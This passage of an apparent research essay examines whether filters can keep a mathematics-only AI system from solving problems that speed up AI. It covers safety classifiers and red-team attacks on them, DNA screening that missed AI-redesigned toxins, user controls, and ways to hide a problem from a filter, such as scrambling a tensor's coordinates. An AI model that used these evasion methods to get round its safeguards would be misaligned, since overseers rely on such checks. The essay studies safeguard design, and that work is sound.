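Developers do this weighing with classifiers, models that read a text and score it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained a set of them against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language setting out permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers for every category. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, added known tricks for getting round safeguards, and trained the classifiers on the results together with a large collection of harmless text.

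One classifier checked the user's input. Another checked the main model's output, and after each word or part of a word it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Sharma and colleagues compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because if a request gets through one layer, the next may still catch it.

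Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got past them on all ten test questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had found one, although some testers extracted part of the harmful information. The early version also refused far too many harmless requests. In automated tests, a later version refused over 95% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 14% when the model had no classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

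In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, and 13 in 695,000 against the older design. That is about half the rate, though two is a small number to base a comparison on. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to the more accurate one, which decided what to refuse. Many false alarms were acceptable from the smaller classifier because it didn't refuse anything itself.

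They saved more with linear probes, which read the main model's own internal numbers while it works. A probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is a list of those internal numbers, w and b are values learnt from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to produce a anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. The final system used a probe for the first stage and a probe combined with a separate classifier for the second. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and over 1,700 hours of attacks produced no method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

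Anthropic has since shown how a developer might introduce such a filter. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions, including many that were very likely harmless, to a less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its own tests. A defender of filters for mathematics could likewise start with a broad filter, offer a weaker system as a fallback so that false positives do less harm to users, and narrow the filter as evidence comes in. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic's filter for AI-development requests already uses such a fallback.

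Some parts of this machinery would carry over to a mathematics-only system more easily than others. A constitution could describe AI bottlenecks as readily as restricted chemicals. Reading the answer would help less, because the system computes it from the problem and so can't add information about the user's purpose, although a finished kernel may be easier to recognize than a request for one. Probes may also have trouble, because they detect what the main model represents internally, and a model that was never trained on text about neural networks can't represent the fact that a schedule is useful for training one. A developer who withheld that knowledge for safety would need a separate model with that knowledge as the filter.

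The reported success against attacks also depends on features of the weapons case. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that someone without expertise can't check scientific claims, so a way around the safeguards is dangerous only if it reliably gives detailed answers to most questions. But an engineer who wants a faster kernel can check an answer by timing it, so one good answer in a hundred attempts would be enough, even if the other 99 were blocked or wrong.

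Disguising questions also made answers less accurate in the weapons case. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% on the plain questions to 32.3% and 49% on two disguised versions. If abstracting a problem reduced accuracy by a similar amount, people who restated their tasks would get much worse answers. But these disguises made the text harder to follow, whereas a good abstraction removes irrelevant detail and leaves a clear mathematical statement, which might even make the problem easier.

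### What DNA screening has achieved

DNA screening is the closest comparison for this last difficulty, because its designers have had to handle orders that look different from known hazards but may do the same thing. A laboratory that wants a gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the company first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and holds any match above a set threshold for further review.

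In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began to test whether this matching would recognize proteins that AI had redesigned. They published the results with a larger team in *Science* in October 2025. According to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025), the researchers used open-source design software to produce more than 70,000 digital variants of 72 legally controlled proteins, then ran the sequences through commercial screening tools. The tools often flagged the natural toxins but missed many of the variants, and one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants.

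The makers of most of the tools then updated their software, and average detection reached 72% of all variants. The 23% figure is for a single tool, so comparing it with this average does not measure the improvement directly. Many of the variants would probably not work as toxins, so detecting the others matters more. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the study's preprint, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to keep their function.

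The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) described how one company achieved this. The design software had changed most of each sequence but preserved the parts the protein's structure depended on, so the company focused its screen on those parts. In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz summed up the aim as judging "what the sequence does, not just how it looks".

The researchers made none of the variants in a laboratory, and Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig criticized the study for relying on computer predictions of danger, according to heise's *Study*. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins. It found that current design tools may not be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it enough to escape the updated screens, according to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026).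 That 2026 paper tested four updated screening tools on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two did about as well as they had on whole sequences, even when the pieces were quite short. Of the others, one missed many harmful pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Detection still fell as the pieces became less similar to the originals.

For that reason, many researchers want to add screens that predict what a protein does. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, pointed out that such a screen would only have to rule out particular harmful functions, not work out the function of every protein, and that developers could start with a small model for one class of toxin. Some existing tools already include elements of function prediction, but the gains so far have come mostly from better matching. Wittmann, Wheeler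 and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no screen built on function prediction was ready for routine use.

A designer of filters for mathematics could borrow two ideas from this work. The first is to look for the part of a problem that is essential to its solution. In the pipeline schedule, that might be the jobs' return trip in reverse order, whatever the user calls the machines. The second is in *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening*, which describes a screen that looks for short stretches of hazardous sequences and of their predicted variants, but skips any also found in known harmless sequences. A list of AI bottlenecks could likewise include probable restatements of each entry and drop any entry that other fields use heavily. Dropping those entries would reduce false positives, but it would also remove the multiplication tensor, and perhaps the polynomials,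 from the list.

DNA screening also suggests that a filter can be worth having even if it becomes less effective over time. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for many years, while advances in protein design gradually undermine it. A filter for AI-accelerating tasks might be similarly useful, if it could first become comparably effective.

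### Where the comparison breaks down

Whether a protein damages human cells depends on its shape and chemistry, regardless of how anyone intends to use it. A screen can therefore establish that a substance is hazardous without knowing why someone wants it. Biologists have good reasons to work with some dangerous substances. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose development involved toxic components of snake venom. When the screen flags a substance, the company can ask for more evidence about the customer.

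Whether a problem is useful for AI depends on the methods AI developers use, so it can't be determined from the problem alone. When Chen and Chow worked on polynomials for the polar factor, nobody could have told from the problem that it would later matter for Muon. If engineers abandon Muon, the same problem may stop being AI-accelerating. A filter's list would therefore have to follow what AI developers do, including work they keep secret.

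Biology also limits how far someone can disguise a toxin. Abel and colleagues note that fewer than one in 10¹¹ protein sequences may perform even a simple binding function, and they argue that the constraints that make working proteins rare also make them predictable. The more a designer changes a toxin, the more likely it is to stop working. A mathematical problem, by contrast, can be restated exactly, as with the rescaled schedule, and an engineer can prove that the two versions are equivalent. Nobody has identified a comparable constraint that separates mathematics useful for AI from the rest.

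DNA companies have a further advantage because most of their customers don't need ricin, so a screen can block it with little inconvenience to anyone else, whereas a great many people need to multiply matrices. The companies also control a physical step, because a sequence on a computer is harmless until someone makes the DNA. A mathematics-only system can't keep an answer from someone who can find it with another program, and anyone can buy the general-purpose solver that OptPipe used.

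Kernels are the closest AI equivalent of a toxin. A program's speed on a particular chip is a physical fact, so a filter with access to the chip could measure whether a kernel speeds up a standard neural-network operation. The engineer can't freely change the array sizes, number format or chip without risking the speed that made the kernel worth requesting. Disguising such a task may therefore make the result less useful to the engineer, as disguising a toxin does for its designer.

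## The case for controlling users and purposes instead of problems

A kernel request contains more evidence of its use than most tasks do. Where that evidence is missing, the company that runs the system (the operator) can examine who is asking, what else they have asked, and what they do with the answer. People who favour this approach think a filter that checks only the problem misses more useful evidence. Some would add that restricting the system to mathematics may achieve its main purpose even if the filter fails, because a system with no knowledge of AI cannot plan its own improvement.

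If the operator has information c about the user as well as the problem x, the verdict becomes f(x, c) instead of f(x), and two people with the same problem can get different verdicts. Take again the 100 people who submit one statement, 30 of them for AI training, where a problem-level filter averages at least 30 errors. Suppose 25 of the 30 work for AI companies, as do five of the other 70. Blocking only the people who work for AI companies would then cause ten errors, because it would allow five people who want the answer for AI training and block five who don't. These numbers are invented, and the improvement shrinks if people can lie about where they work.

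### Evidence outside the problem

An identity check ties an account to a person and often to an employer. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name and lets the operator treat an AI engineer differently from a chemist. But an employer is only a rough guide to purpose. Levent Alpöge, for example, works at Anthropic, and he worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. An AI company can also hire a contractor with no visible connection to it.

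With vetted access, applicants describe a project, and the operator or an outside panel must approve it before they can submit tasks. Reviewers can then compare each task with the project, and can ask for an explanation if, say, a group that applied to study chemical bonds starts requesting job schedules. This suits a small number of established users. It is slow, it favours people at well-known institutions, and someone who plans ahead can propose a project that needs the same mathematics as their real purpose. For example, a person who wanted polynomials for Muon could apply as a physicist simulating quarks.

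Terms of use can cover what happens after the operator releases an answer. Users might promise to keep the answers out of AI development and allow the operator to inspect their work. A large company might keep such a promise to avoid a lawsuit. But violations are hard to detect, because an algorithm doesn't show where it came from and the operator can't see into a private data centre. A contract also binds only the people who agree to it, not the AI companies that read a user's published results.

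Reviewing a user's whole history provides evidence that no single problem contains. An account might submit a schedule in which jobs return through every machine in reverse order, then ask for polynomials that push numbers towards 1, then pose a puzzle about moving blocks of numbers between a small store and a large one. Each request could come from another field, but few people outside AI need all three. If one user in a thousand is trying to speed up AI, and each request is ten times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else, the first request raises the probability to about 1%, the second to 9% and the third to 50%. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, so it overstates the effect if some other field often needs two of them together. An engineer who copied OptPipe's method by hand would also send a similar scheduling problem every time the model or the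 cluster changed.

Users can defeat this review by spreading their requests over several accounts or competing services. Identity checks help link the accounts, but linking requests across services would also require the operators to share their records. The review also fails when a user needs only one request, as might be the case for a tensor decomposition that thousands of programs could reuse. And it requires the operator to keep and read records of unpublished research, which mathematicians and companies have good reason to resist.

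### When the operator is an AI developer

All these controls depend on the operator wanting to keep AI work out. The unreleased models behind the latest mathematical results belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose business is training AI models. Such a company has more to gain from an AI-accelerating answer than almost any customer, and it has the engineers to apply that answer. Its staff pass its identity checks, and it can waive its own terms of use. Reviewing customers' requests for signs of AI work may even show the company which bottlenecks its competitors are trying to remove.

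A ban that applied only to customers would therefore protect the operator's lead over its competitors without doing much to slow AI development. To slow it, the ban would have to cover the operator's own use, and someone outside the company would have to check the internal logs as well as the customers'. Alternatively, a separate organization could run the system and hold AI developers, including the one that built it, to the same rules as everyone else. Both arrangements need the backing of a government or a binding agreement, because the company could otherwise withdraw when the answers became valuable enough.

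### The review of cryptography research

The United States has some experience screening mathematics by subject. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography. Then university researchers began to publish ciphers. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced in 1977. RSA relies on the fact that computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product.

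The recipient chooses primes p and q and publishes their product n and another number a. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes the remainder when mᵃ is divided by n. With p = 3, q = 11 and a = 3, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. The recipient uses the primes to work out a secret number, here 7, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. An eavesdropper who could factor n could also work out the secret number and decrypt the message. A fast method of factoring whole numbers would therefore break the cipher, but a paper presenting one would not have to mention codes. Landau asked whether the NSA proposed to suppress research on factoring.

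*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA feared open research might give foreign governments ciphers the agency couldn't break, alert them to weaknesses in their own, or expose weaknesses in American codes. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last until 2030, so one published result could do damage for decades. But banks and other businesses also needed good ciphers, and too much secrecy would leave them open to fraud and foreign sabotage.

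The early attempts at control went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, warned a professional society that papers at its coming symposium might violate arms export law. The society held the symposium anyway, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress anything. The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device he had invented secret or face a fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason and no end date. The government withdrew it within months, after protests.

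The law the employee cited was also extremely broad. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, noted that the export rules covered any technical data that someone could use or adapt to make a listed weapon. A federal court had pointed out that this included the basic principles of the diesel engine, since military trucks have diesel engines. A rule against any mathematics useful for AI would be too broad in the same way. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that applying the export rules to the ideas of private cryptographers was unconstitutional, though its opinion was not binding.

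In 1980 the American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group of eight academics and the NSA's general counsel. The agency suggested a law that would make it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without permission. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or accept the result.

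Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, argued that basic research was hard to distinguish from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. Critics of problem filters make a similar argument about AI. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review and that withholding results would damage the field. In a passage that Landau quotes, he told the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

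Wallerstein reported that the NSA had handled about 46 papers, found security implications in two, and settled both cases with the authors. Landau put the total at 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Pierce nevertheless judged the scheme a failure, quoting the journalist James Bamford's remark that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) was more favorable, stating that the procedure was still in effect, the agency had asked for few changes, and there seemed to be no lasting harm to research.

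Both verdicts could be largely correct, although Bamford's remark seems too strong if Wallerstein's figures are right, since the field published fewer than 100 papers a year. A voluntary review that rarely leads to requests for changes does little harm to research, but it also can't stop an author who refuses to cooperate. According to the figures, the NSA objected to few of the papers submitted to it, but they don't cover the papers it never saw. The agency worried that one "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage. A company that filters AI-accelerating tasks has the same reason to worry about a single very good algorithm.

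Conditions for the review were also unusually good. Wallerstein pointed out that only a few dozen people, most of whom knew one another, worked on cryptography, and that the NSA used cryptography itself and could judge the papers. Its reviewers had a finished paper with the author's name on it. A filter on a public system would have to judge requests from strangers in every branch of mathematics, often before anyone knew the answer.

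Control by subject could also come too late. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes how three Israeli computer scientists found a way for people to prove that they know a secret, such as an access code, without revealing any of it. After they had presented the result at conferences and applied for an American patent, the US government ordered them to keep it secret. Influential supporters helped them get the order lifted.

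Export licensing of encryption products was closer to what advocates of user controls want. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) reproduces the agency's written answers to a newspaper's questions. The agency said that licensing decisions depended on the type of equipment, its proposed use and the intended user, and that it approved more than 90% of the cryptographic products the State Department referred to it. It also said it knew of no restrictions on exporting RSA for authentication, which means proving who sent a message. RSA uses the same kind of calculation to authenticate a message as to hide one, so officials were distinguishing between uses of the same mathematics. They could do this because they were licensing products, which manufacturers build for a particular job and ship to a known customer, rather than the mathematics itself, which had appeared in *Scientific American* in 1977.

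### What ignorance of AI prevents

User controls deal with people who want to speed up AI. Keeping knowledge of AI out of the system is meant to stop the system from improving itself. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) worked out how a developer might build a system with great ability and very little knowledge. He assumed a difficult starting point, in which AI systems could already build better AI systems, nobody understood how they worked inside, and commercial pressure ensured people would use them anyway.

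His idea was to direct this ability towards making a system smaller. In his notation,

Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smaller)) → smaller-AI.

The base AI rewrites the object AI to find the shortest version (the minimum description length, or MDL) that can still learn well enough to pass a set of tests. Facts would be among the first things removed, since they take up space and are easy to teach again. Chinese vocabulary is an example, because nobody can work it out by reasoning alone. The developer would then teach copies of the small system one narrow subject each, using material that people had checked. Every task would start from the same saved state, so that nothing learnt in one task carried over to the next.

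Plans for acting in the world would also disappear, because they depend on facts that the system doesn't need for learning. To plan its own improvement, for example, a system would have to know something about how it works and how to change its weights. It would also have to know where they are stored, which it can't deduce from the axioms of arithmetic.

The method would remove less knowledge of computing than of other subjects. Drexler expected the small system to retain, perhaps only implicitly, knowledge from the formal sciences, in which he included both mathematics and computer science. One useful specialist he described is a "computer architect", whose designs could make AI cheaper. To pass the tests, the small system must also remain capable of improving AI systems, so Drexler was relying on later restrictions on what the specialists learn and remember. He warned that developers could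 combine safe specialists into a dangerous system, and that there is no sharp boundary between the reasoning needed to design a circuit and that needed to plan a strategy.

Filtering problems is easier when the goal is to keep the system ignorant of AI than when it is to control users. The requests that would tell the system most about AI are written in the language of neural networks, which makes them the easiest to catch. A person can get past the filter by abstracting the problem, but this removes most of the information about AI. Starting each task from the same saved state would erase most of what the system still learned. The system could not then recognize a suspicious series of requests, so the operator would have to keep the record of past requests elsewhere.

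### Rapid progress without an agent

Even in complete ignorance, the system could still contribute to rapid progress in AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, in which better AI produces still better AI at increasing speed, is automating research. Specialized AI tools can take over the many tasks of AI development one after another, producing better tools that speed up the remaining tasks. As people do less of the work, the technology improves recursively, although no single system has to rewrite itself or pursue a goal of its own.

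A mathematics-only system could easily be one of those tools. Suppose an engineer finds that computing polar factors is slowing down training. Another program restates the task as approximation theory, the mathematics-only system returns the polynomials, and test software confirms that they work. The mathematics-only system has then helped make the next model cheaper to train without learning anything about AI or planning anything. That next model may be better at finding and restating bottlenecks, and it may not be confined at all. Drexler listed among the risks of his own model that advanced AI services could help people build dangerous agents.

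His 2015 proposal was meant to make powerful systems safer to use once AI had begun to improve rapidly, so it did not address this problem.

The speedup from a mathematics-only system depends on how much AI research people can hand to it. If a fraction p of research time goes to tasks that can be stated as mathematics, a system that did those tasks instantly would make research at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Research would be at most 1.25 times as fast if p were a fifth, and twice as fast if p were a half. Experiments that require training a network would still take time, so the system would not produce explosive AI progress alone. But the formula leaves out that other AI tools can take over some of the remaining work, and that training that needs less compute lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

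Drexler worried less about speed than people who want to filter out AI problems do. In his 2019 report, he argued that people could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop without slowing it down. He also argued that a system with broad knowledge of the world, such as a translation system, can keep to a limited task, which weakens the case for keeping it ignorant. A developer who accepts his account of how research accelerates but still wants it to go more slowly would need to control the people and programs that submit the problems. Automated research might be easier to detect than an engineer with one good question, because it would keep sending new tasks. But an outside reviewer would see those tasks only with access to the company where the loop was running.

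## Whether AI use can be recognized from mathematical form

Controls on users depend on records that an AI company may refuse to share, so it matters how much a filter could learn from the problem alone. That depends on how the submitted problem is related to the AI problem behind it. They may be the same problem in different notation, or the same problem in different coordinates, where every number has changed but a short calculation converts one answer into the other. They may also be different problems, where the answer to the submitted one happens to help with AI.

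### The same problem in other notation

Renumbering the entries of each 2 × 2 matrix moves the eight ones of the multiplication tensor to other places in its 4 × 4 × 4 array. Each of the array's three directions has four labels, which can go in 24 orders, so there are at most 24³ = 13,824 versions, and a filter could compare a submitted array with all of them. For 4 × 4 matrices, the maximum is about 9 × 10³⁹, far too many to try.

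The filter can handle larger arrays by turning each one into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. It draws a point for every label and for every 1 in the array, uses a different colour for each direction's labels, and joins each 1 to its three labels. If two arrays differ only in their labels, their graphs differ only in the names of the points. Deciding whether two graphs match in this way is the graph isomorphism problem. Nobody has found a method that provably solves it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But software such as Nauty has long made the problem easy in practice, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields*.

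A filter could treat a set of inequalities like OptPipe's in the same way, with points for the unknowns and the inequalities. It would have to compare only the pattern and ignore the durations, which change from one cluster to the next. But an engineer might write the same schedule with different inequalities, replacing the unknown finishing time for each operation with a separate 0-or-1 unknown for every combination of job, machine and time slot. The two versions have different numbers of unknowns, so their graphs can't match. The filter's designers could list the standard versions of each problem, or have a language model translate every request into one of them. But the filter would miss a request that the model mistranslated.

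### The same problem in other coordinates

Suppose the user replaces a₁ with x₁ − x₄ and writes x₂, x₃ and x₄ for the other entries of the first matrix. Two of the four formulas for 2 × 2 multiplication become

c₁ = x₁b₁ − x₄b₁ + x₂b₃  
c₂ = x₁b₂ − x₄b₂ + x₂b₄

and the other two only change letters. The array now has ten nonzero entries instead of eight, so no renumbering can turn it back into the original. Strassen's seven products still work, though. The first of them, (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), becomes x₁(b₁ + b₄).

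A user can disguise the array better by applying random invertible matrices P, Q and R to its three directions, one to each. If the original tensor is a sum of R₀ terms u⊗v⊗w, the disguised tensor is a sum of R₀ terms Pu⊗Qv⊗Rw. The user submits the disguised tensor, receives a decomposition and applies the inverses of P, Q and R to get a decomposition of the original with the same number of terms. This takes a few lines of code, and the submitted array usually looks like 64 unrelated numbers.

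The disguise may make the search harder. Strassen's terms contain only −1, 0 and 1, but in random coordinates the system has to consider many more values, and the recovered answer may contain awkward fractions. In arithmetic modulo 2, every number is 0 or 1 in any coordinates, so the range of values doesn't grow. Changing coordinates can even help, and DeepMind had AlphaTensor work on the multiplication tensor in many random coordinate systems because the variety improved its results.

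To recognize a disguised problem, a filter would have to solve the tensor isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two arrays are the same up to a change of coordinates in each direction. Equivalently, two arrays are isomorphic if the first can be turned into the second by swapping slices (the flat layers of an array), multiplying a slice by a nonzero number, and adding one slice to another that is parallel to it.

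Grochow and Qiao (2019), in *Isomorphism problems for tensors, groups, and cubic forms*, gave several reasons to think tensor isomorphism is hard. They showed that it is equivalent to problems from different fields, including isomorphism of certain groups, algebras and cubic polynomials. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would give one for all the others, and nobody has found one. They also showed how to turn any two graphs into two tensors that are isomorphic exactly when the graphs are, so tensor isomorphism is at least as hard as graph isomorphism.

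In practice it is much harder. Grochow and Qiao reported that the programs available in 2019 could solve one version of the problem for 10 × 10 × 10 arrays with entries modulo 13, but not for 100 × 100 × 100 arrays, although such an array takes up only a few megabytes. Those sizes are close to those of the tensors for multiplying 3 × 3 and 10 × 10 matrices, respectively. Programs for graphs often fix one point and work out what follows, and a graph with 16 points offers only 16 choices. An array direction with 16 coordinates modulo 13 contains about 7 × 10¹⁷ vectors, and any of them could correspond to a single coordinate in the disguised version.

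None of this proves the problem is hard, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. But some cryptographers have relied on its difficulty. Li and colleagues mention two proposals for digital signatures, MEDS and ALTEQ, that competed in the first round of a US government call in 2023 and would be insecure if someone found a fast way to solve the problem. For arrays whose entries come from a number system with q elements, the best general method described in their 2026 paper takes roughly q^(L^1.5) time, where L is the sum of the array's three side lengths.

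For almost everything it passes, a filter also has to conclude that two arrays are not isomorphic. Producing P, Q and R is enough to show that they are isomorphic, but there is no such simple way to show that they are not. *On the algebraic proof complexity of Tensor Isomorphism* (2023) began the study of how algebraic proofs might show non-isomorphism.

The filter's task is easier if the user scrambles the array only with rotations and reflections, perhaps to keep rounding errors small. For this restricted problem, Li and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that works on nearly all random arrays over a finite number system. The multiplication tensor is far from random, but it has a simple structure. For 2 × 2 matrices, the slice belonging to each entry of the first matrix contains exactly two ones, and no two slices have a one in the same position. The slices therefore have equal lengths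 and are at right angles to one another, and rotations and reflections preserve both properties. A filter could check for them almost instantly, but the tensor for cyclic convolution, a common operation in signal processing, would also pass. A user who chose P, Q and R freely would destroy both properties.

### Recognizing matrix multiplication

Comparing arbitrary arrays with each other is difficult in general, but a filter only has to compare each submitted array with a few known targets. Matrix multiplication is an exception to the general difficulty because it has so much structure.

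To see why, hold the entries b₁ to b₄ of the second matrix fixed. Each entry of the answer is then a sum of multiples of a₁ to a₄, and these multiples form a 4 × 4 matrix M(b). Its determinant, a number that is zero exactly when a matrix has no inverse, is

det M(b) = (b₁b₄ − b₂b₃)².

The expression in brackets is the determinant of the second matrix. If the user changes the coordinates of the a's and c's, this only multiplies the left side by a constant. If the user changes the coordinates of the b's, each b on the right becomes a mixture of several. Either way, the result is still a constant times a perfect square, which is very unusual for a 4 × 4 × 4 array. For w × w matrices, M(b) has w² rows and its determinant is the w-th power of a w × w determinant.

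*Randomized polynomial-time equivalence between determinant and trace-IMM equivalence tests* (Murthy, Nair and Saha, 2020) gives an algorithm based on this fact. The algorithm computes the determinant, takes the w-th root, and calls a separate routine to test whether the root is an ordinary w × w determinant after a change of coordinates. If so, it finds the rest of the coordinate change by solving linear equations. Finally, it puts random numbers into both the submitted tensor and its own reconstruction, and accepts the match only if the results agree.

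Garg, Gupta and colleagues (2019) present the separate routine in *Determinant equivalence test over finite fields and over Q*. Multiplying a matrix on the left or the right by another matrix with determinant 1 doesn't change its determinant. A change of coordinates alters the form of these symmetries but can't remove them. The routine finds them by solving linear equations, separates the left from the right, and uses them to work out the hidden coordinates.

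Together, the two papers give the following guarantees for the tensor that describes multiplication of two w × w matrices, where w is at least 2. The algorithms make random choices and have a low probability of failure.

| Numbers in the array | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|
| Complex numbers | Polynomial time, if the computer can do exact arithmetic and find the roots of polynomials |
| Remainders modulo a prime p | Polynomial time, if p is greater than (3w²)⁵ |
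| Fractions | Polynomial time for any fixed w, if the computer can also factor whole numbers quickly |

The condition on p comes from Murthy and colleagues, who say they did not try to find the best possible limit. For the determinant routine, Garg and colleagues set a weaker condition: the number system must have at least 10w⁴ elements, and p must not divide w(w − 1).

The combined result requires a prime above 248,832 for 2 × 2 matrices and above about 255 million for 4 × 4 matrices, so it doesn't cover arithmetic modulo 2. This gap matters here because AlphaTensor's best-known discovery, a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of the 49 that Strassen's method needs, works only modulo 2. However, nothing in either paper suggests that recognition is hard in that case. The theorems also leave out rectangular matrices. Their multiplication tensors have similar symmetries,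 so a similar test seems likely to work, but someone would have to design it.

Working with fractions is harder because it requires factoring whole numbers, the problem on which RSA relies. Garg and colleagues proved that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, a fast way to find the hidden coordinates of a 2 × 2 determinant in fractions would also give a fast way to factor a large class of whole numbers. Murthy and colleagues showed that finding the hidden coordinates of a matrix multiplication tensor is as hard as finding those of a determinant.

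But a filter can work without the user's exact coordinates. Garg and colleagues' second algorithm avoids factoring by allowing answers in a larger number system, such as one that includes the square root of −1. It should carry over to matrix multiplication, because the algorithm of Murthy and colleagues calls the determinant routine only once for a three-directional array.

Allowing more numbers can produce false positives. Quaternions are four-part numbers that engineers use to describe the rotation of spacecraft and of objects in computer graphics. If one builds M(b) from the rule for multiplying quaternions, its determinant is

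(b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + b₄²)²,

which is also a perfect square. With complex numbers, a change of coordinates turns this sum of four squares into b₁b₄ − b₂b₃, so a filter that allowed them would mistake quaternion multiplication for matrix multiplication. With real numbers no change of coordinates can do this, because a sum of squares is never negative and b₁b₄ − b₂b₃ can be. The two tasks also have different answers. Over the real numbers, multiplying quaternions takes at least eight multiplications and multiplying 2 × 2 matrices takes seven.

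A user might also round the scrambled numbers to a few decimal places, so that the determinant was only close to a perfect square. The theorems assume exact numbers, so the filter would need a tolerance, and one that was too loose would also match other problems.

Mathematicians have found comparable tests for several other families of polynomials, but each family needs its own test. Some searches for a hidden simple form are much harder. *Testing Equivalence to the Hamiltonian Cycle Polynomial* (2026) cites a proof by Baraskar, Dewan, Saha and Sinha that it is NP-hard to test whether a change of coordinates can make a polynomial sparse, meaning that it has few terms. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The exception for matrix multiplication matters for AI, but it gives no general method for adding entries to a filter's list.

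### Rice's theorem

A broader objection seems to apply when a task includes a program to be improved. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means the output, if any, that a program gives for each input.

No checker can always tell whether a program multiplies matrices. Suppose one could. Take any program A and write a program B that runs A, ignores its output and then multiplies two matrices. B multiplies matrices only if A eventually stops, so checking B would show whether A stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can always decide whether another program stops.

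Rice's theorem does not rule out a filter that recognizes AI-accelerating programs. The theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input. Usefulness to AI depends on more than that. Two kernels can give identical outputs for every input, but only the faster one makes training cheaper. A program can also become useful to AI without any change in its behaviour, when someone invents a training method that needs it.

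The theorem also concerns a checker that never makes a mistake about any program. A filter can tolerate some mistakes, and it can reject programs it cannot analyse. Many tasks, including the 64 equations for 2 × 2 multiplication, contain no arbitrary program.

Rice's theorem limits one part of the filter's work, establishing what an unfamiliar evaluator tests. A user could write an evaluator that starts testing matrix multiplication only after a long calculation whose outcome is hard to predict. The operator could accept only evaluators written in a restricted language that makes such tricks impossible, or run each evaluator for a fixed time and record what it does. Either rule would inconvenience some honest users, but neither would conflict with the theorem.

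### Hiding a problem and hiding a purpose

In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (1989), Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian approached the question from the user's side. A user wants to know f(x) but can't compute it. An oracle is a machine that can compute f and will answer any question the user sends. The paper examines when the user can send a disguised question y, receive f(y) and work out f(x) from it without the oracle learning x.

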